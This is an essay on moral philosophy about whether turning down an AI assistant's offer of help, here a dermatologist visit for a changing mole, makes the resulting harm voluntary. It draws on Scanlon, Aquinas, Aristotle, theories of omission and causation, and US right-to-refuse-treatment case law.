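# Does declining an AI's offer make the resulting outcome voluntary?

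## The question, the terms and the argument to be tested

In morality and law, it matters a lot whether people chose what happened to them. A climber who signs a gym's waiver usually has a weaker complaint about a fall than one who signed nothing. In *The Significance of Choice* (1986), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon wrote, "Choice has obvious and immediate moral significance," and he was still working out its source nearly forty years later. Turning down help is an awkward case. Suppose an AI assistant offers help that would prevent a harm, the person does not take it up, and the harm follows. Did the person choose the harm, and do they now have less of a claim to help or sympathy?

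### One case in five versions

Ana's AI assistant has access to her photos. It compares pictures taken months apart, detects that a mole on her shoulder has changed shape and color, and messages her offering to book a dermatologist. No booking follows. A year later, a doctor finds late-stage melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The example assumes that if Ana had seen a dermatologist at the time of the message, the mole would have been removed while a cure was still likely.

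That much leaves out why Ana did not go. There are at least five possibilities:

- Ana understands what the mole might be, thinks about it and says no.
- Ana swipes the message away among forty others and never thinks of it again.
- Ana would like to go but cannot afford the visit.
- Ana has long since learned to expect no care from anyone, and an appointment does not strike her as something meant for people like her.
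- Nobody, the assistant included, ever told Ana what a changing mole might mean, and she takes the offer to be about her looks.

In all five cases, the assistant's log records nearly the same thing, an offer with a date and no appointment. An insurer or relative who saw only the log might well conclude that Ana had her chance.

People have always ignored good advice, and capable assistants mostly change how much of it they receive. An assistant that can read a person's photos, bank statements and calendar finds problems that no human adviser would have had time to look for. It offers remedies without being asked (some assistants already contact their users unprompted) and makes each one easier to accept, often with a single tap. Suppose a doctor would have made Ana two such offers in a year and the assistant makes two hundred. If she turns down the same share of each, she ends the year with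 a hundred times as many missed remedies, though she has been no more careless. A refusal also looks worse afterward when accepting would have been easy.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised a society-wide version of the worry in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which he called "the opt-out problem". He described "people opting out of AI-enabled benefits" and compared them to the anti-vaccine movement and the Luddites. He feared a feedback loop in which the people least able to make good decisions turn down the technologies that would improve their decisions, fall further behind and perhaps end up as a "dystopian underclass". He did not think it "ethically okay to coerce people", so he hoped for better public understanding of science, possibly with AI's help. He also suspected that the problem would "peter out over time", since most people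 eventually adopt new technology when the choice is up to them as individuals.

Amodei called this outcome a "moral blemish" on AI's advances. This matters for Ana's case because someone who thought that opting out made the gap voluntary, and that nobody has a claim based on a voluntary harm, would have no obvious reason to call it that.

### The terms

A remedy is anything that would prevent, cure or lessen a harm if the person took it up. The dermatologist's appointment counts, and so would a treatment that only slowed the cancer.

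An offer is a proposal that gives a person a new option and leaves the old situation open to them if they decline. Philosophers have mostly defined offers by contrast with threats, because they wanted to know when a proposal coerces. Kiener's entry *Coercion* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a point of comparison, which Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article started the modern debate, called the baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a procedure for applying it, which is to split the proposal into its two conditional halves, pick the half whose result the person likes less, and compare that result with the baseline. The assistant's proposal to Ana splits into "if you say yes, I will book a visit" and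 "if you say no, I will not". Assuming she would rather have the visit, the second half is the one to compare. Its result, no visit booked, is how things stood before the message, so the proposal is an offer.

However, "how things stood" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. The Ana who cannot pay faces a milder version of this problem. If her society owes her a skin check, then "you can have one if you pay" is less than she should have had anyway, even though it adds to the options she actually had. But the assistant did not create that shortfall, and its message is an offer in all five versions relative to what Ana could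 expect on an ordinary day.

Declining an offer means saying no to it. Ignoring an offer, postponing it and never receiving it all differ from declining, although in everyday speech "she didn't take it up" covers all four. The Ana who swipes the message away has ignored the offer. The Ana who is short of money has postponed it if she tells herself that she will go next spring.

For a voluntary act, a rough definition by the philosopher John Hyman will do to begin with. As the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* article on *Action, Knowledge, and Will* reports it, a person does something voluntarily if and only if they do not do it out of ignorance or compulsion. (Stricter tests exist, including one that asks whether the person had any acceptable alternative.)

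A voluntary outcome is a result that one can credit to a person's will, as opposed to one that merely follows from something they did or left undone. Scanlon (2013) illustrates the difference in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*. You are rushing to finish a project when a box on your screen demands that you install an update, and you click "Agree" without reading the terms. Later you wonder whether the small print assigned half your income to Bill Gates. You meant to click, but it would be strange to say that you meant to give away half your income. Ana is in a similar position when she swipes, since she meant to clear her screen.

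### Whose doing it was and who has to bear it

"Responsible" covers two ideas, and the case against Ana depends on how they connect. Scanlon (2019), in *Health Care and Responsibility*, put them as two questions. The first is whether the outcome reflects what the agent is like. This is a question of attributability, meaning whether an act or result is properly a person's own and open to appraisal. The second is whether others have done enough for the person by giving them the opportunity to avoid a bad outcome. This is a question of substantive responsibility, which a person has for a burden when they have no complaint, or a weaker one, against others about bearing it.

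In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Colburn (2008) discusses an example that separates whether an act is someone's own from whether they should bear the resulting loss. A strong swimmer walks past a shallow pond, sees a baby drowning, and jumps in and saves it, ruining a wristwatch. The rescue is entirely the swimmer's own act, and the swimmer deserves praise for it. Yet the swimmer might reasonably expect compensation for the watch, because anyone in that position would have had to do the same.

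Colburn himself distrusts the distinction. He objects that Scanlon describes what the two notions are used for without saying clearly what they are, and that the watch example has other explanations. Perhaps it is simply right to compensate people for losses that come from doing their duty, or perhaps paying for watches keeps people from hesitating at the edge of ponds. These are good objections to treating the example as proof of two kinds of responsibility. They do much less to weaken the modest claim that matters for Ana, which is that whether the outcome was her doing and whether she has to bear the loss are separate questions. Both rival explanations depend on that claim, since each gives a reason to compensate someone for a loss that came from their own fully deliberate act.

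Being the author of an act is also different from being to blame for it. Hyams (2019), in *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice*, notes that a person can be the author of an act, such as opening a window, without giving anyone grounds to praise or blame them. So even if the late diagnosis were Ana's doing, she would not necessarily have done anything wrong.

On the definition in Stemplowska's *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, a person who is substantively responsible for an outcome has no complaint that it *arose*, but may still have a claim to assistance on other grounds. In her example, which comes from Scanlon, a woman hears the warnings about a toxic waste removal, grows curious and climbs the fence. Perhaps she cannot complain that she fell ill, but she might still have a complaint if nobody covers her medical costs.

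The best way to handle all this may be the method in Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, which is to name the moral consequence at stake before asking what would have to be true of the person to justify it. In Ana's case there are several possible consequences, since her refusal might affect who pays for her treatment, her place in a queue, whether she can complain about the assistant's maker, or how sorry her friends feel for her. Because sympathy is a reaction to a person and help is something that others may owe, a reason to withhold sympathy need not be a reason to withhold help.

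### The argument

The case for saying that Ana brought this on herself, and has less to ask of others as a result, can take the form of five premises:

1. A remedy was available.
2. The person declined it.
3. The declining was voluntary.
4. A harm that a voluntarily declined remedy would have prevented is itself voluntary.
5. A voluntary harm gives its bearer a weaker claim on others, or none.

It follows that Ana's late-stage melanoma gives her a weaker claim on others, or none. The first three premises describe what happened to Ana, and the last two are general principles. Each premise is somewhat plausible.

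Premise 1 seems plainly true, since the appointment existed and the assistant could have booked it. Threats restrict a person's freedom, as Kiener says, while offers seem to extend it, so the message seems only to add to what Ana could do about her health.

The appeal of premise 2 is largely practical. Other people cannot see into Ana's head, and they have to act on something. Scanlon describes a gym that is closing down and notifies its members that it will give whatever they leave in their lockers to charity after April 1. One member resolves to fetch his shoes and tennis racquet, then forgets. He never decided to give them up, but the gym may still dispose of them, because he had the choice even though he did not make one. That is close to what happens when Ana swipes the message away, and it suggests that treating silence as a no is sometimes fair. (Scanlon adds that the size of the stakes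 can matter, and a tennis racquet is not a melanoma.)

Premise 3 seems hard to deny when nobody pressured Ana. A person alone on a sofa with a phone shows no outward sign of compulsion. Denying the premise can also be disrespectful. Scanlon says one reason people want to make their own choices is that being denied them marks a person as less than competent. Telling an adult that her "no" was not really hers can carry the same insult.

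Premise 4 moves the argument from what Ana did to what happened to her. It assumes that her answer made the difference, since the cancer was not caught early but would have been if she had said yes. Hyams describes a notion of authorship that requires the agent to have caused the outcome and the outcome to stem from an appropriate exercise of agency. Philosophers disagree about what counts as appropriate, and on some of the broader proposals authorship extends even to what people bring about by forgetting, or by not paying attention when they should have. On those proposals, Ana's swipe might count as an appropriate exercise of agency. If a remedy would only have lessened a harm, the premise covers at most the part of the harm that the remedy would have removed.

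Premise 5 has the longest history. Lawyers know it as *volenti non fit iniuria*, roughly "no wrong is done to the willing". Voorhoeve's *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* examines a version that Scanlon named the Forfeiture view, on which someone who could have avoided an outcome but "knowingly passed up this choice" cannot complain of the result. This view reflects the idea that people have a basic moral power to make outcomes legitimate by consenting to them. Scanlon calls that idea will-based and rejects it. Fairness to those who pay for the outcome also supports the premise. When the social policy scholar Julian Le Grand tied risky behavior to eligibility for state-funded health care, Scanlon called the position "harsh, but not without plausibility".

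Ordinary opinion seems to support premise 5 too, though mainly in its weaker form. Voorhoeve cites a series of studies in which respondents tended to give priority to reducing harms that people cannot avoid over harms that they can, but were generally willing to spend significant resources on the avoidable harms as well. These findings fit "a weaker claim" much better than "none".

The argument assumes that "voluntary" means the same thing from premise 3 through premise 5, and it may not. Colburn reports that the philosopher Serena Olsaretti distinguishes two senses. In the first, an act is voluntary if the person intended it and, so far as they deliberated, it resulted from that deliberation. In the second, an act is voluntary unless the person did it because they had no acceptable alternative. Olsaretti matches the first sense to attributability and the second to substantive responsibility.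 Suppose the Ana who cannot afford the visit goes through her budget, thinks hard and types "no". Her refusal is voluntary in the first sense, which is enough for premise 3. But premise 5 is about what others owe her, so the second sense is the relevant one, and in that sense her refusal may not be voluntary.

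## When not acting makes a result voluntary

Under Premise 4, a harm is voluntary if a voluntarily declined remedy would have prevented it. Aristotle gives an early version of this idea in *Nicomachean Ethics* (around 350 BC), where he describes a man who is ill voluntarily, "through living incontinently [without self-control] and disobeying his doctors". The man could once have stayed well, but he threw away his chance. Aristotle compares him to someone who cannot get back a stone he has thrown, although it was up to him whether to throw it.

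By this comparison, Aristotle would look at the day of the message, when Ana could still act. She couldn't excuse herself by saying that her illness is out of her hands because, by the time a doctor finds her melanoma, it is too late to catch it early. This seems right, since almost any result is beyond a person's control by the time it arrives.

Still, Aristotle's patient is a worse match for Ana than he first appears. He made himself ill by the way he lived, which included disobeying his doctors, whereas Ana did not make her mole change. He also seems to have known what he was doing. Aristotle says that a voluntary act starts in an agent who is aware of the particular circumstances, and that someone who acts because of ignorance and later regrets it has acted involuntarily. That would excuse Ana if she thought the offer was about her looks.

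Aristotle counts the acts of children and animals as voluntary, and spur-of-the-moment acts too, but he reserves "choice" for what someone settles on after deliberating. He also thinks people deliberate about means, not ends. They wish to be healthy and choose the acts that will make them healthy. In this sense even the disobedient patient did not *choose* to be ill, and if Ana chose anything, she chose to skip a visit.

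### The helmsman and his duty

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas gave a rule for when the result of doing nothing can be attributed to the person who did nothing, in *Question 6. The voluntary and the involuntary* of his *Summa Theologiae* (online at New Advent). Something is voluntary if it proceeds from the will, either directly, because the will acts, or indirectly, because it does not act. His example of the indirect kind is a ship that sinks because the helmsman has stopped steering. But Aquinas attributes the sinking to the helmsman only if he "can and ought to act". If the helmsman was unable to steer, or if nobody had entrusted the helm to him, the sinking is not attributed to him, even if his absence caused it.

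This rule does not require a decision. Aquinas thinks a person can be at fault without even an inner act, by not willing what they could and should have willed. The rule could therefore apply to Ana if she swipes the message away without thinking. It does not apply if she cannot afford the visit, because it covers only cases where a person both can and should act.

The "ought" half is harder to apply. A helmsman owes it to the people on board to steer, but it is unclear to whom Ana would owe an appointment about her own shoulder. She might owe it to herself, but many philosophers doubt that there are duties to oneself, because it seems that a person could cancel such a duty whenever they liked. She might owe it to her children, if she has any. But then, if a mother and a childless woman swiped away the same message in the same state of mind, only the mother's cancer would be voluntary.

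Or Ana might owe it to whoever pays for her treatment to avoid the harm. An insurer probably has this duty in mind, but it makes the argument circular. Under premise 5, others owe Ana less because the harm was voluntary. If the harm was voluntary only because she ought to have avoided it, and she ought to have avoided it only because others would have to pay, then others owe her less because of her duty to spare them the cost, and calling the harm "voluntary" adds nothing to the argument.

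On a weaker reading, Ana "ought" to have gone in the sense that going would have been wise. She did fail to do that, at least if she had the money and the facts. But this reading makes the harm from every imprudent omission voluntary, including tooth decay from not flossing.

Requiring an "ought" at all is also a poor way to pick out the results that reflect what someone wanted. Suppose that Ana is ninety, has a failing heart, and understands what the mole might be. She reasonably decides that she would rather not spend her remaining time in clinics. She has neglected no duty, so Aquinas's rule does not count the cancer as voluntary, even though she refused deliberately. The same rule might count the cancer as voluntary for a young mother who swiped without reading. The "ought" does explain fairly well why people sometimes answer for results they never thought about.

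### Whether an omission causes anything

Premise 4 also assumes a connection between Ana's staying home and her late diagnosis, and philosophers disagree about what that connection could be. Bernstein's *The Metaphysics of Omissions* begins with a gardener who fails to water a plant, which then dies. Some philosophers think the gardener's failure is nothing at all, and that talk of omissions is just a useful way of speaking. Others identify it with whatever the gardener did instead, such as painting a fence, or with a negative fact about the gardener. Bernstein has defended the view that an omission consists at least partly of a merely possible event, in this case the watering that did not happen.

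These views all have problems. For example, if the gardener could have watered the plant in any ten minutes of the week, then no particular thing he did that week was his failure to water it. Similarly, Ana could have seen a dermatologist on any of dozens of days, so nothing she did on a given Tuesday was her not going.

Whether an omission can be a cause depends on what causation is. On production theories, a cause passes something like energy to its effect, as one falling domino knocks over the next. An absence has no energy to pass on, so the cancer cells caused the damage, not Ana's staying home. On dependence theories, roughly, one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, so Ana's staying home clearly counts as a cause.

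The claim that only production is real causation isn't enough to reject premise 4. Bernstein describes two levers. Pressing one sets off a weapon that kills civilians, and failing to press the other does the same. Someone who knowingly lets the second weapon go off seems just as responsible as someone who sets off the first.

But the dependence test covers far too many omissions. Suppose your neighbor promises to water your plants while you are away but forgets, and the plants die. They would have lived if the neighbor had watered them, but also if the mail carrier had, or the Queen of England, who is the standard example in this literature. By the dependence test, all of these people killed your plants. The same problem arises in Ana's case. A doctor would have caught the cancer if Ana's sister had noticed the mole and driven her to a clinic, or if the assistant had sent a second message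 explaining what melanoma is. The harm depended on these omissions as well as Ana's, so dependence does not single her out.

The most popular way to single someone out is to appeal to norms. The philosopher Sarah McGrath proposes that an omission causes a result if and only if both occur and the omitted act would have been a "normal would-be preventer" of the result. Because the neighbor promised to water the plants, the neighbor's watering would have been a normal way for them to survive, but the Queen's would not have been.

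Ordinary judgments fit this account fairly well. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, asked 58 people about an invented ball game in which a player does not warn a teammate about an opponent, who then knocks the teammate out of the game. When the rules allowed the player to speak, 72% said his silence caused the teammate's exit, compared with 24% when the rules forbade it. In a second experiment, with 65 people, two workers both failed to oil a machine. 92% said one worker's omission caused the breakdown if she was the official backup, compared with 21% if nobody expected her to do it. Both samples are small, but the differences are large. Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues, in *Causation, Norms, and Omissions*, likewise found that people tend to pick out norm violations as causes, and that they pick omissions as readily as actions.

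An appeal to norms initially helps premise 4, because the norms need not be duties. *Absence and Abnormality*, a paper on the same puzzle, explains McGrath's view with the example of someone who does not water their own plants. The owner's omission counts as a cause, but Jeff Bezos's failure to water them does not, because there is a standard of care for one's own property. People normally look after their own bodies too, so Ana's omission could count as a cause of her late diagnosis even if she had no duty to anyone to see a doctor.

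However, relying on what is normal creates a problem, because normality can be partly a matter of statistics, and statistics change. If nearly everyone ignores health messages from their assistants, Ana's swipe is normal and hardly stands out as a cause. If most people have learned to tap "yes" ten years later, the same swipe departs from the norm and does stand out. Ana's will is the same in both cases, so the outcome should be voluntary in both or in neither.

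Relying on norms also makes it hard to use causation as independent evidence against Ana. An insurer who says "her refusal caused this" has probably already assumed that she should have accepted. Several people can also violate a norm at once. In the version where Kate was the backup, about 95% of respondents said that the other worker's omission also caused the breakdown. If the assistant should have explained the danger and did not, its maker's failure could be a cause alongside Ana's refusal.

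### Remedies that would not have worked

The philosopher Carolina Sartorio defends the further limit that an omission cannot cause a result that would have happened anyway. In Sartorio (2004), *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, a man sees a child drowning and deliberately does not jump in. He does not know that the water is full of sharks, which would have stopped him from reaching the child. Sartorio says he is responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for the death. A doctor who does not operate on a brain tumor also does not cause the patient's death if the tumor was too deep to remove.

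For the Ana who cannot afford the visit, the price has the same role as the sharks. If she had tapped "yes" and the clinic had turned her away, her cancer would still have gone undetected. Her "no" made no difference, even if she thought carefully before answering. The log doesn't show this because it records only her answer, not what would have happened if she had said "yes".

This may seem to excuse people too easily whenever someone else would also have failed to act. In a case Sartorio discusses, two workers at a chemical plant must press separate buttons at the same moment to prevent an explosion. Each, unaware of the other's decision, keeps reading a magazine. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone, and Sartorio argues that neither omission caused it. She still holds both workers responsible, because two wrongs should not cancel each other out. If the second button had jammed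 instead, the first worker would have been lucky and would not be responsible for the explosion.

Suppose that Ana ignores the message and that her insurer would have wrongly refused to pay if she had said yes. On Sartorio's reasoning, neither can use the other as an excuse *if* both did wrong. This counts against the insurer, but it counts against Ana only if she had something like the workers' duty to press the button. Such a duty is the "ought" in Aquinas's helmsman example, and it is no easier to establish here.

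### Deciding not to act

Perhaps premise 4 needs something closer to the will than causation, such as a decision not to act. In *Reply to Sartorio*, the philosopher Randolph Clarke describes Tom, who goes home to sleep while his friends vow to drink until morning. Tom intentionally omits to join them in toasting the sunrise, even though he is asleep at the time. On Clarke's account, an omission is intentional because an intention with the right content, such as an intention not to join in, causes some of what the person goes on to think and do. The intention does not have to cause the omission itself, so the account is compatible with Clarke's doubt that absences can cause or be caused.

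Clarke supports the requirement with an example. Diana sees a child drowning in a pond and decides not to jump in. At that moment, a chip that scientists have put in her brain happens to take over and causes everything she thinks and does next. She does not jump in, just as she had decided, but Clarke says that she does not *intentionally* omit to jump in, because her decision had no influence on what followed.

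Sartorio offers a rival account, which Shepherd's *Causalism and Intentional Omission* describes and criticizes along with Clarke's. In Sartorio's example, someone sees a drowning child, thinks about whether to jump in, and eats an ice cream instead. Sartorio says that the intention *not* to jump in is irrelevant. On her account, the person did not jump because they never formed the intention to jump, and that earlier omission was intentional because they had considered the reasons and voluntarily failed to form the intention.

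Clarke objects that this explains one intentional omission by another, and that a person can weigh the reasons and still fail to make up their mind. Shepherd gives an example of such a failure, in which he wonders whether to get a beer while watching basketball, gets distracted and never decides. He has not intentionally omitted to decide. Shepherd finds Clarke's own account unsatisfactory too, because almost any intention causes *some* later thought or behavior. He proposes that the intention must create a disposition not to do the thing.

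The dispute matters most for people who postpone deciding. On all three accounts, Ana intentionally omits to go if she thinks the matter over and says no, but not if she swipes the message away without thinking, because then she intends only to clear her screen. If she instead reads the message, worries about it for a week, and gradually turns to other things, she nearly fits Sartorio's description of someone who considers the reasons and never forms the intention to act. Clarke and Shepherd would say that she never decided anything. Their view seems more plausible, since a person who is still undecided would be surprised to learn that she had refused.

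Even a clear decision doesn't establish everything premise 4 requires. In *Omissions*, their review of Clarke's 2014 book, Nelkin and Rickless report that Clarke thinks a person can be responsible for something under one description and not under another. Ana may have decided not to see a dermatologist without deciding to let a melanoma spread, even though both descriptions can fit the same year of her life.

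### Harms that a person intends, foresees or knows nothing about

In rare cases, a person intends the harm that follows their refusal, as when someone stops taking insulin in order to die. The refusal is then a means to the result, and it is hard to deny that the result is voluntary.

More often, the person foresees the harm without wanting it. Shepherd's example is Jack, who promises to water your plants and goes skiing instead. Jack does not aim to leave the plants dry, but he knows that he will. Philosophers disagree about whether he leaves them dry intentionally. Aristotle gives the example of sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm, which no one would do for its own sake. He calls such acts mixed, but closer to voluntary, because the sailors know what they are giving up and judge that the loss is worth it. If Ana had known for certain that skipping the visit meant late-stage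 cancer, and had accepted that in order to stay out of hospitals, her cancer would be voluntary in the same sense as the loss of the cargo.

But people who turn down remedies usually foresee only a *risk*. Suppose the assistant makes Ana two hundred offers in a year, each about a problem that has an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm if she does nothing. If she declines them all, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. She can foresee that something will probably go wrong, but not that it will be her skin, and she is right to expect no harm from declining any single offer.

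In such a case, she knowingly accepts the risk. It does not follow that she accepts the harm in the way the sailors accept losing their cargo. A driver who crashes has not done so voluntarily just because he knew crashes happen. It may still be fair that a person who accepts a risk should live with the results, like the climber who signed the gym's waiver. But that is a claim about who should bear the consequences of a risk, and it can be true even if the harm was not voluntary.

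Then there is ignorance. Aquinas divides it by its relation to the will:

- A person may not know something that they had no duty to know, and would have acted differently if they had known. His example is an archer who takes proper precautions and still hits a passer-by. This makes the act involuntary.
- A person may be ignorant because they preferred not to know, or because they neglected to find out what they could and should have known. This ignorance is itself voluntary.
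- A person may not know what they are doing but would have done it anyway, like a hunter who shoots at a stag and kills an enemy he already wanted dead. Aquinas calls this "non-voluntary", since nobody can will what they do not know about.

If nobody told Ana about changing moles, she is like the archer. Her insurer might respond that she would have said no even if she had known. If that is true, she is like the hunter, and on Aquinas's view the result still did not come from her will.

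The case in which Ana swipes the message away is the difficult one, because she could have read it. Clarke thinks that people can be to blame for things they fail to notice, such as forgetting to buy milk on the way home after promising to. Roughly, someone who was free to do what they should have done is to blame for an unwitting omission if their lack of awareness falls below a standard that fits their abilities and situation. Nelkin and Rickless point out a problem with basing that standard on the person's own record. If Keisha has a good memory but rarely bothers to use it, her record is poor, so the standard for her is low and she is hardly ever to blame. A user who has always swiped everything away would get the same undeserved excuse. A standard based on what people can manage seems better, and it would have to allow for the forty other messages.

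If Ana does fall below the right standard, she has been careless, and someone might fairly criticize her for not reading. But her carelessness does not make the cancer something she willed. Aquinas partly agrees, even though he is stricter about negligence than most modern writers. He says that negligent ignorance still makes an act involuntary "in a certain respect", because the person would not have acted that way if they had known.

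Premise 4 is therefore false as it stands. Under a more defensible version, a harm is voluntary if accepting the remedy would have prevented it and the person declined while intending the harm or knowingly accepting it as a consequence of declining. This version covers very few of the missed remedies that an assistant's log would contain. It might not even cover the case in which Ana thought about the mole and said no, unless she took the harm to be likely.

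### Death after a refusal of treatment

The law has had to address a clear case of refusal, in which a competent patient turns down life-sustaining treatment, knowing they will die without it, and dies. If premise 4 were right, the death would be voluntary, and it would be natural to call it suicide.

American courts have mostly declined to treat the refusal of life-sustaining treatment as suicide. The leading state case is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Matter of Conroy* (1985), in which the guardian of an elderly nursing-home resident sought to remove her feeding tube. The court reasoned that a patient who refuses treatment lets the disease take its natural course, so the death results mainly from the disease and not from a self-inflicted injury. It added that such patients may not intend to die, and may badly want to live, but without the tubes, surgery or drugs.

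Twelve years later, the U.S. Supreme Court used the same reasoning in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997) to uphold New York's ban on assisted suicide. New York let patients refuse life support, and a federal appeals court had found the ban inconsistent with this, reasoning that ending or refusing lifesaving treatment "is nothing more nor less than assisted suicide". The Supreme Court rejected that view. It called the distinction between letting a patient die and making that patient die "important, logical, rational, and well established", and based it on causation and intent. A patient who refuses a ventilator dies of the underlying disease and may not intend to die, while a patient who takes a lethal drug dies of the drug and must intend to die.

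The Court drew a related distinction between results doctors intend and results they only foresee. *Right to Pain Relief*, a guide on the website of Louisiana State University's law school, explains that supporters of assisted suicide had argued that a ban on it would also have to cover heavy doses of painkillers that shorten life. The Court disagreed, because the earlier death from painkillers is a side effect of the care.

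Critics can reply that this is a legal convenience, which lets courts respect refusals without admitting that they permit suicide. The New Jersey court had made a similar point in 1971, in *John F. Kennedy Memorial Hospital v. Heston*, a case about a blood transfusion. It thought that the difference between passively submitting to death and actively seeking it "may be merely verbal", since an adult could seek death by starvation as well as by a drug. It conceded that letting an illness run its course was arguably different, but only slightly unless the treatment itself was dangerous. A skin check has very little risk, so Ana's refusal would be hard to defend under *Heston*.

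The critics have a strong case on causation. If a greedy heir switches off a patient's ventilator, no court will say that the disease caused the death. Nor can a parent who withholds insulin from a diabetic child blame the diabetes. In a lawful refusal, the patient has a right to refuse treatment, whereas the heir had no right to interfere and the parent had a duty to act. The courts seem to decide first who was entitled to do what, and then describe the cause of death to match, much as the people in the ball-game experiment did. People also tend to judge harm from inaction more leniently than harm from action, which may help the courts' description sound natural.

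The point about intent is better, because there is a real difference between patients who want to die and patients who want to live without the treatment. But it does not cover patients who refuse treatment in order to die, and the law generally protects their refusals too, again mainly because patients have a right to refuse.

So the cases show that a legal system can treat a refusal as entirely the patient's own without treating the death as self-inflicted. Under premise 4, the second would follow automatically from the first. The cases do not show that the disease is the only cause of death, or that no such death is voluntary. They also leave open what the patient could claim from others. A court could agree that the melanoma killed Ana and that she did not kill herself, but still find that a negligent doctor owes less in damages because she turned down treatment.

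## When saying no is itself a voluntary act

Circumstances can constrain a person's choice as much as a gunman can, so the absence of compulsion by other people isn't enough to establish premise 3, that the person declined voluntarily. Serena Olsaretti's definition of the voluntariness that matters for substantive responsibility allows for this, since it counts a choice as non-voluntary if the person makes it because the alternatives are unacceptable.

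She explains the definition with two stories, which Colburn retells. Daisy lives in a city in a desert. She wants to leave, but she stays because she knows she would die on the way. Nobody prevents her from going, so she is free to leave, but she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence that nobody can get through. She is not free to leave, but she is happy there and the fence has nothing to do with her reasons for staying, so she stays voluntarily.

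The main alternative to refusing an offer is accepting it, so Ana's refusal is non-voluntary if she says no because saying yes would be unacceptable. She is like Daisy if paying for the visit would mean missing her rent. The ninety-year-old Ana who would rather keep out of clinics is like Wendy. She would be staying home for her own reasons even if the only dermatologist in town had retired the week before.

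Olsaretti wants an objective standard for which options are unacceptable. Colburn shows why with a man who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink. If his opinion set the standard, he would drink champagne at a party non-voluntarily and would not be responsible for choosing it. Olsaretti has no complete standard, as Bornschein (2022) notes in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, but she counts an option as unacceptable if it leaves basic needs such as food, water or shelter unmet. *Voluntariness and Migration* (Ottonelli and Torresi 2024) uses a longer list that includes being with one's family and not suffering severe humiliation. The longer list seems right for remedies too. If a hospital shares its records with immigration officers, a free appointment there could separate an undocumented mother from her children.

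### What the person believes about the options

Colburn amends the definition to deal with mistakes. A robber points an empty gun at a bank manager called Hilda, who opens the safe because she thinks he will shoot her otherwise. Later he threatens another manager, Grace, with the gun loaded. She has heard Hilda's story and assumes the gun is still empty, but she opens the safe anyway because she dislikes her employers. Grace acted voluntarily despite the danger, because it was not her reason for opening the safe, whereas Hilda acted non-voluntarily even though she could have refused safely.

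People can make both kinds of mistake about remedies. Suppose Ana says no because she thinks the visit would cost $900 that she needs for rent, when her insurance covers it. Like Hilda, she acts non-voluntarily, even though a good remedy was available. Or suppose she thinks the visit is free and says no because she dislikes doctors, when the clinic would have sent her a ruinous bill. Like Grace, she acts voluntarily, even though she had no acceptable way to get the remedy. So premise 1 can be true when premise 3 is false, and premise 3 can be true when premise 1 is false.

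An insurer might say that the first Ana should have looked up her coverage. Colburn answers a similar objection by treating the two failures separately. She may be to blame for not checking, but that does not change whether her later refusal was voluntary.

In her reply to Colburn, Olsaretti accepts his point about beliefs but asks whether counting only some kinds of belief is justified. This matters for the Ana who thinks the offer is about her looks. She is mistaken too, but about what will happen if she refuses. She says no because she sees no point in going, not because accepting seems unbearable. By Olsaretti's definition her refusal is voluntary, which is hard to believe of someone who had no idea what she was turning down.

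The definition gives this result because it counts any choice without one particular defect as voluntary. Ottonelli and Torresi set more conditions. They call migration voluntary only if the migrants were not coerced, had acceptable alternatives, can go back, and did not decide on false information that made the difference. The last condition would cover Ana's mistake if she would have gone had she known the truth. What an adviser has to tell her is a separate question. Premise 3 needs a similar list of conditions, because Olsaretti's is only one of them and meeting it alone proves fairly little.

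### Refusing on principle

Suppose Ana understands the danger and can afford the visit, but every clinic within reach uses the assistant. She thinks its maker built it on stolen medical records and that benefiting from it would be wrong. If she refuses for that reason, is her refusal voluntary?

Colburn would say yes. His other amendment is that an option counts as unacceptable only if it involves serious harm to the chooser, or to people whose well-being the chooser treats as their own. He adds this restriction because morality often leaves only one acceptable option. A swimmer who ruins a watch saving a baby has no morally acceptable alternative, but isn't forced in the way that the prospect of being shot forces Hilda. Without the restriction, the rescue would be non-voluntary, and on Colburn's view the swimmer would deserve no praise for it.

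Colburn tests the amendment on Carlos, who takes a farm job that exposes him to dangerous pesticides because he will otherwise starve. Carlos takes this job non-voluntarily. In a second version, he could also grow coca for the drug trade in decent working conditions, but he refuses because he thinks it is wrong, and takes the pesticide job. Colburn accepts the awkward conclusion that Carlos now takes it voluntarily, since Carlos deserves praise for turning down the coca. He adds that there may be other reasons to improve the conditions on the farm.

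Olsaretti rejects this amendment and thinks the moral character of the options should count. According to Ottonelli and Torresi, she is worried that people who act on their principles would otherwise be liable for whatever burdens result. She also thinks a forced choice can still be someone's own, because it can be deliberate. Ottonelli and Torresi reply that the worry arises only if choosing voluntarily is enough to make a person liable for all the consequences, and they see no reason to think it is. For example, governments subsidize child care even though people usually have children voluntarily.

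This reply seems right. Olsaretti's worry is about premise 5, and we can answer it there without describing Carlos's conscience as something that happened to him. A principled Ana would probably be annoyed to hear that her refusal was forced, but she might still have a good claim to treatment.

### Whether someone wrongfully limited the options

Robert Nozick thought that whether a person acts voluntarily depends on what limited their options. Limits set by nature leave the action voluntary, and limits set by other people make it non-voluntary only if those people had no right to do what they did. He imagined a man and a woman who marry each other because everyone they would have preferred has already married someone else. Each can choose only this marriage or none, but the others had the right to marry whom they chose, so the couple marries voluntarily. Nozick said the same of a worker who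 has to take a bad job or starve, as long as nobody violated the worker's rights.

On this view, Daisy stays in her city voluntarily, since a desert cannot violate anyone's rights. Wendy may not be staying voluntarily, if whoever built the fence had no right to build it. Olsaretti reaches the opposite verdict in each case.

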